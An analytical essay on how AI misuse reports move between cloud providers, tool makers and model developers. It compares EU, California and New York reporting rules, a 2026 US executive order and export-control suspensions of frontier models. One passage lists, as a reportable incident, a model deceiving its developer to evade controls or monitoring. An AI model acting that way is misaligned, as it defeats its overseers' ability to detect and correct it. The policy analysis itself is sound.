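Suppose a thief steals the password of an engineer at a Dutch design firm. The firm pays for a coding tool, and the tool's maker buys access to a frontier model from a cloud provider, which runs the model itself, as AWS does on Bedrock. Over a weekend, the thief uses the tool to write and debug the code for an attack on a group of Belgian hospitals. The hospitals lose access to their records for four days and cancel hundreds of operations. Nobody dies, but the damage comes to €40 million. On Monday, a classifier flags some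 of the thief's requests, and a reviewer at the cloud provider realises what they were for.

The reviewer can see that the requests came from the coding tool's account, but probably not which firm or engineer was behind them. The tool's maker could find that out from its own records if asked. The design firm doesn't know that it has lost a password, and the developer that trained the model has seen none of the requests.

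The published terms for Bedrock suggest what might happen next. AWS looks for breaches of its own rules and the model developer's. It holds customers responsible for what their users type and what the model writes in reply, so the tool's maker would be responsible for the thief's exchanges with the model, even without knowing about the thief. AWS can ask the maker for an explanation and can suspend its access. But a suspension would take the model away from every programmer who uses the tool, so AWS would have good reason to ask for an explanation first. The maker could then block the stolen login and tell the design firm to change its passwords.

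The three companies could do all this in an afternoon without telling the developer. AWS doesn't promise in these terms to tell developers about misuse, and it rules out sharing the stored text with them. It could presumably still describe an attack in its own words, and its unpublished contracts with developers may require it to do so.

If the tool's maker had bought Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic would probably notice the attack first, because it operates Claude there. Microsoft would depend on Anthropic for a warning.

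### Reporting the attack in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to the "providers" of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice, sets out one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting give OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of such models, and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In the hospital case, the provider is therefore the developer. The code uses other terms, such as "licensees" and "downstream providers", for companies further along the chain.

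Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but they must comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

A developer that signs the code must give the AI Office a report on the model and its risks by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit a shorter report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The report must explain how safeguards differ between versions of a model, such as Fable and Mythos. The code doesn't explicitly require it to explain how they differ between platforms. But the developer must update the report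 if the model's integration into other software changes materially, so adding the model to a popular coding tool might require an update.

The code lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer might admit only vetted users to its API, or widen access gradually "based on post-market monitoring". Neither is required, but the developer's safeguards must take account of its "release and distribution strategy". The AI Office could therefore reasonably expect more from a developer that launches on three clouds in one day than from one that starts with its own app. If the developer finds the risks unacceptable after release, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

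After release, the developer must monitor what the model can do and what effects it has, including in the developer's own products. For use elsewhere, the code suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, and searches of public forums and known malware. It doesn't expressly require the developer to obtain records from a cloud provider, although its preamble recognises that co-operation may involve agreements to share information. But the monitoring must be "appropriate", and a developer that sells as much through clouds as Anthropic does might struggle to defend monitoring that gathers no information from them.

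The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The hospitals got their records back, so the five-day deadline probably applies. It runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. If the cloud provider says nothing and a newspaper names the model three weeks after the attack, the developer can report almost four weeks after the attack and still be on time.

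The code requires the developer to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell downstream companies and users how to report them. The cloud provider would therefore know how to report an incident, but the code doesn't require it to do so.

The final report is harder for the developer. It is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved and must analyse the cause, including the prompts that led to the harm. On Bedrock, AWS holds those prompts and may have deleted them by then. The code requires only what the developer knows, so the developer could report honestly and still leave out the most useful evidence.

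### The same attack in California and New York

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the developer probably wouldn't have to report the hospital attack at all. The law, known as SB 53, covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
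- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. This attack did €40 million of damage, which is too little to qualify, and it would not have qualified at any amount because the thief directed it himself.

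If an AI agent had carried out a much larger attack by itself, the developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law doesn't require developers to look for incidents on other companies' platforms, or require cloud providers to report incidents to developers. Amazon also trains models, but a developer's duty covers only "its frontier models", so Amazon wouldn't have to report misuse of Claude. Members of the public may also report incidents.

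SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. At release, the developer must publish a transparency report with the release date, intended uses, general restrictions and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how much outsiders were involved. A system card is enough if it contains all this. The developer doesn't have to list the platforms that offer the model or describe the safeguards on each.

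The law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that begins a staged release with fifty approved customers who use the model for their own work must therefore publish its report at that first stage. Read literally, the definition could also cover giving a cloud provider a copy before launch day, which would force the developer to publish before any customer had access. The legislature may not have intended this.

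SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes some of their promises enforceable. If a developer's framework promised staged access for the riskiest models and the developer skipped the stages, the state's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each violation. Even for the smallest company that could face this penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity would probably matter more.

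New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) explains that the final version matches some of California's key definitions but gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident. That is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the period may start later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which the governor says the 72 hours run from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. A developer that investigated for three weeks before making that determination could apparently still report on time.

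Developers in New York will also have to publish a transparency report. As in California, it must include the release date, supported languages and types of output, according to AlgeriaTech's summary of law firms' analyses. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the act does not regulate companies that deploy other companies' models as a separate group. The lawyers' summaries don't mention a duty to obtain information from platforms. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules, so it may be able to add such a duty.

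| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | The Act is binding; the code is voluntary | Binding | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| What the developer provides at release | Risk report to the AI Office | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Time allowed for a first incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
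| When the clock starts | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Is the hospital attack reportable? | Probably, within 5 days | Probably not | Probably not, if the definition matches California's |
| Must the developer obtain information from platforms? | No express duty | No | None mentioned in the lawyers' summaries |

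### Duties that nobody has

Several companies can stop the thief. The cloud provider can suspend the coding tool's account, the tool's maker can block the login, and the design firm can change the password. This overlap helps because any one of them may be slow to act.

The developer's reporting duties also overlap. After a much larger attack, it might have to report to the EU and both states, each with its own deadline. Both states can accept suitable federal rules on incident reporting in place of their own (Davis Polk confirms this for New York), which would reduce the duplication if such rules existed.

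But none of the laws described here clearly requires the cloud provider, the tool's maker or the design firm to tell the developer. No one has to warn the other cloud providers either, and the thief could open a new account with one of them. The design firm and the hospitals may have to report the breach under other laws, such as data protection laws, but those reports wouldn't necessarily reach the developer.

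Private contracts may fill some of these gaps. A developer could require AWS to report serious misuse within hours, much as O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023, and some developers may already do so. But outsiders can't read these contracts to check their terms, and the companies can weaken them without telling anyone.

A narrow legal duty would help a good deal. A cloud provider that confirmed serious misuse could be required to tell the developer within one day what kind of misuse it was and how the user got past the safeguards, without sharing the customer's text. In the hospital case, the EU's five-day reporting period would then begin by Tuesday instead of three weeks after the attack. Cloud providers would reasonably ask what counts as serious. Even the EU code leaves the criteria for reporting incidents unclear, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations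 in Force*.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The US federal government chose a voluntary approach at first. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". (Anthropic's similar term, Covered Model, has nothing to do with this order.)

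The agencies also had to design a framework for staged release, under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help to choose. Developers can refuse to take part, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

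The order also created a clearinghouse through which government and industry can share information about software flaws and fix them. This could help the hospitals' software suppliers repair the flaw that the thief used. But the clearinghouse isn't for reporting misuse of a model, so it doesn't ensure that the developer hears about the thief.

On 30 June, Anthropic went further than the order by promising to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It also promised to share the new safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them. These promises have no fixed deadline or penalty, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it knows about. The company wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers.

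### Export controls as a recall

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a binding power to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

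The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited two provisions. The first restricts exports for military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But the order applied to foreign nationals from every country, and Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

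To restrict foreign nationals inside the United States, the Commerce Department relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats an American company's release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably count. It is much less clear that letting her question the model would count, because she never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Commerce has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone was not a release.

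Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay points to a similar case. Giving a foreign person in the United States the version of a program that computers run is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the program's source code from it.

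Some lawyers find the government's position more reasonable. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that it is cautious to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also considers the legal authority plausible. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his main complaint is that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent rules for when to use it.

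A court might have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case after access returned.

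Even if the order was lawful, it was a clumsy way to recall a model. Rasser (2026) objects in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no trusted, standard process for assessing a model's risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a Belgian hospital's security team.

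Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that the administration had chosen voluntary review and rejected compulsory licensing only ten days earlier. This criticism is fair politically but weaker legally, because the June order says only that its own section on releasing models doesn't authorise licensing. The order leaves export powers unchanged.

The approved list for Mythos 5, which came two weeks later, was a narrower remedy. The government's letter also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so nobody had to check each user's nationality (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

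The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would force companies to build a shutdown mechanism into their AI systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes the bill. Such a mechanism could speed up a recall, but officials would still need a standard for when to order one.

It is also unclear how far the June order bound the other companies. The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, and AWS withdrew the models from Bedrock because Anthropic asked it to. If AWS had refused, the government might have had to send AWS a separate letter.

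Business customers may also have duties under such an order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company could be responsible for a deemed export if its foreign employees reach a controlled model through a coding tool or an automated agent. It advises companies to find every such connection and to check whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model. To find out, an American firm that used the coding tool in the hospital case would have to ask the tool's maker, which might have to ask the cloud provider.
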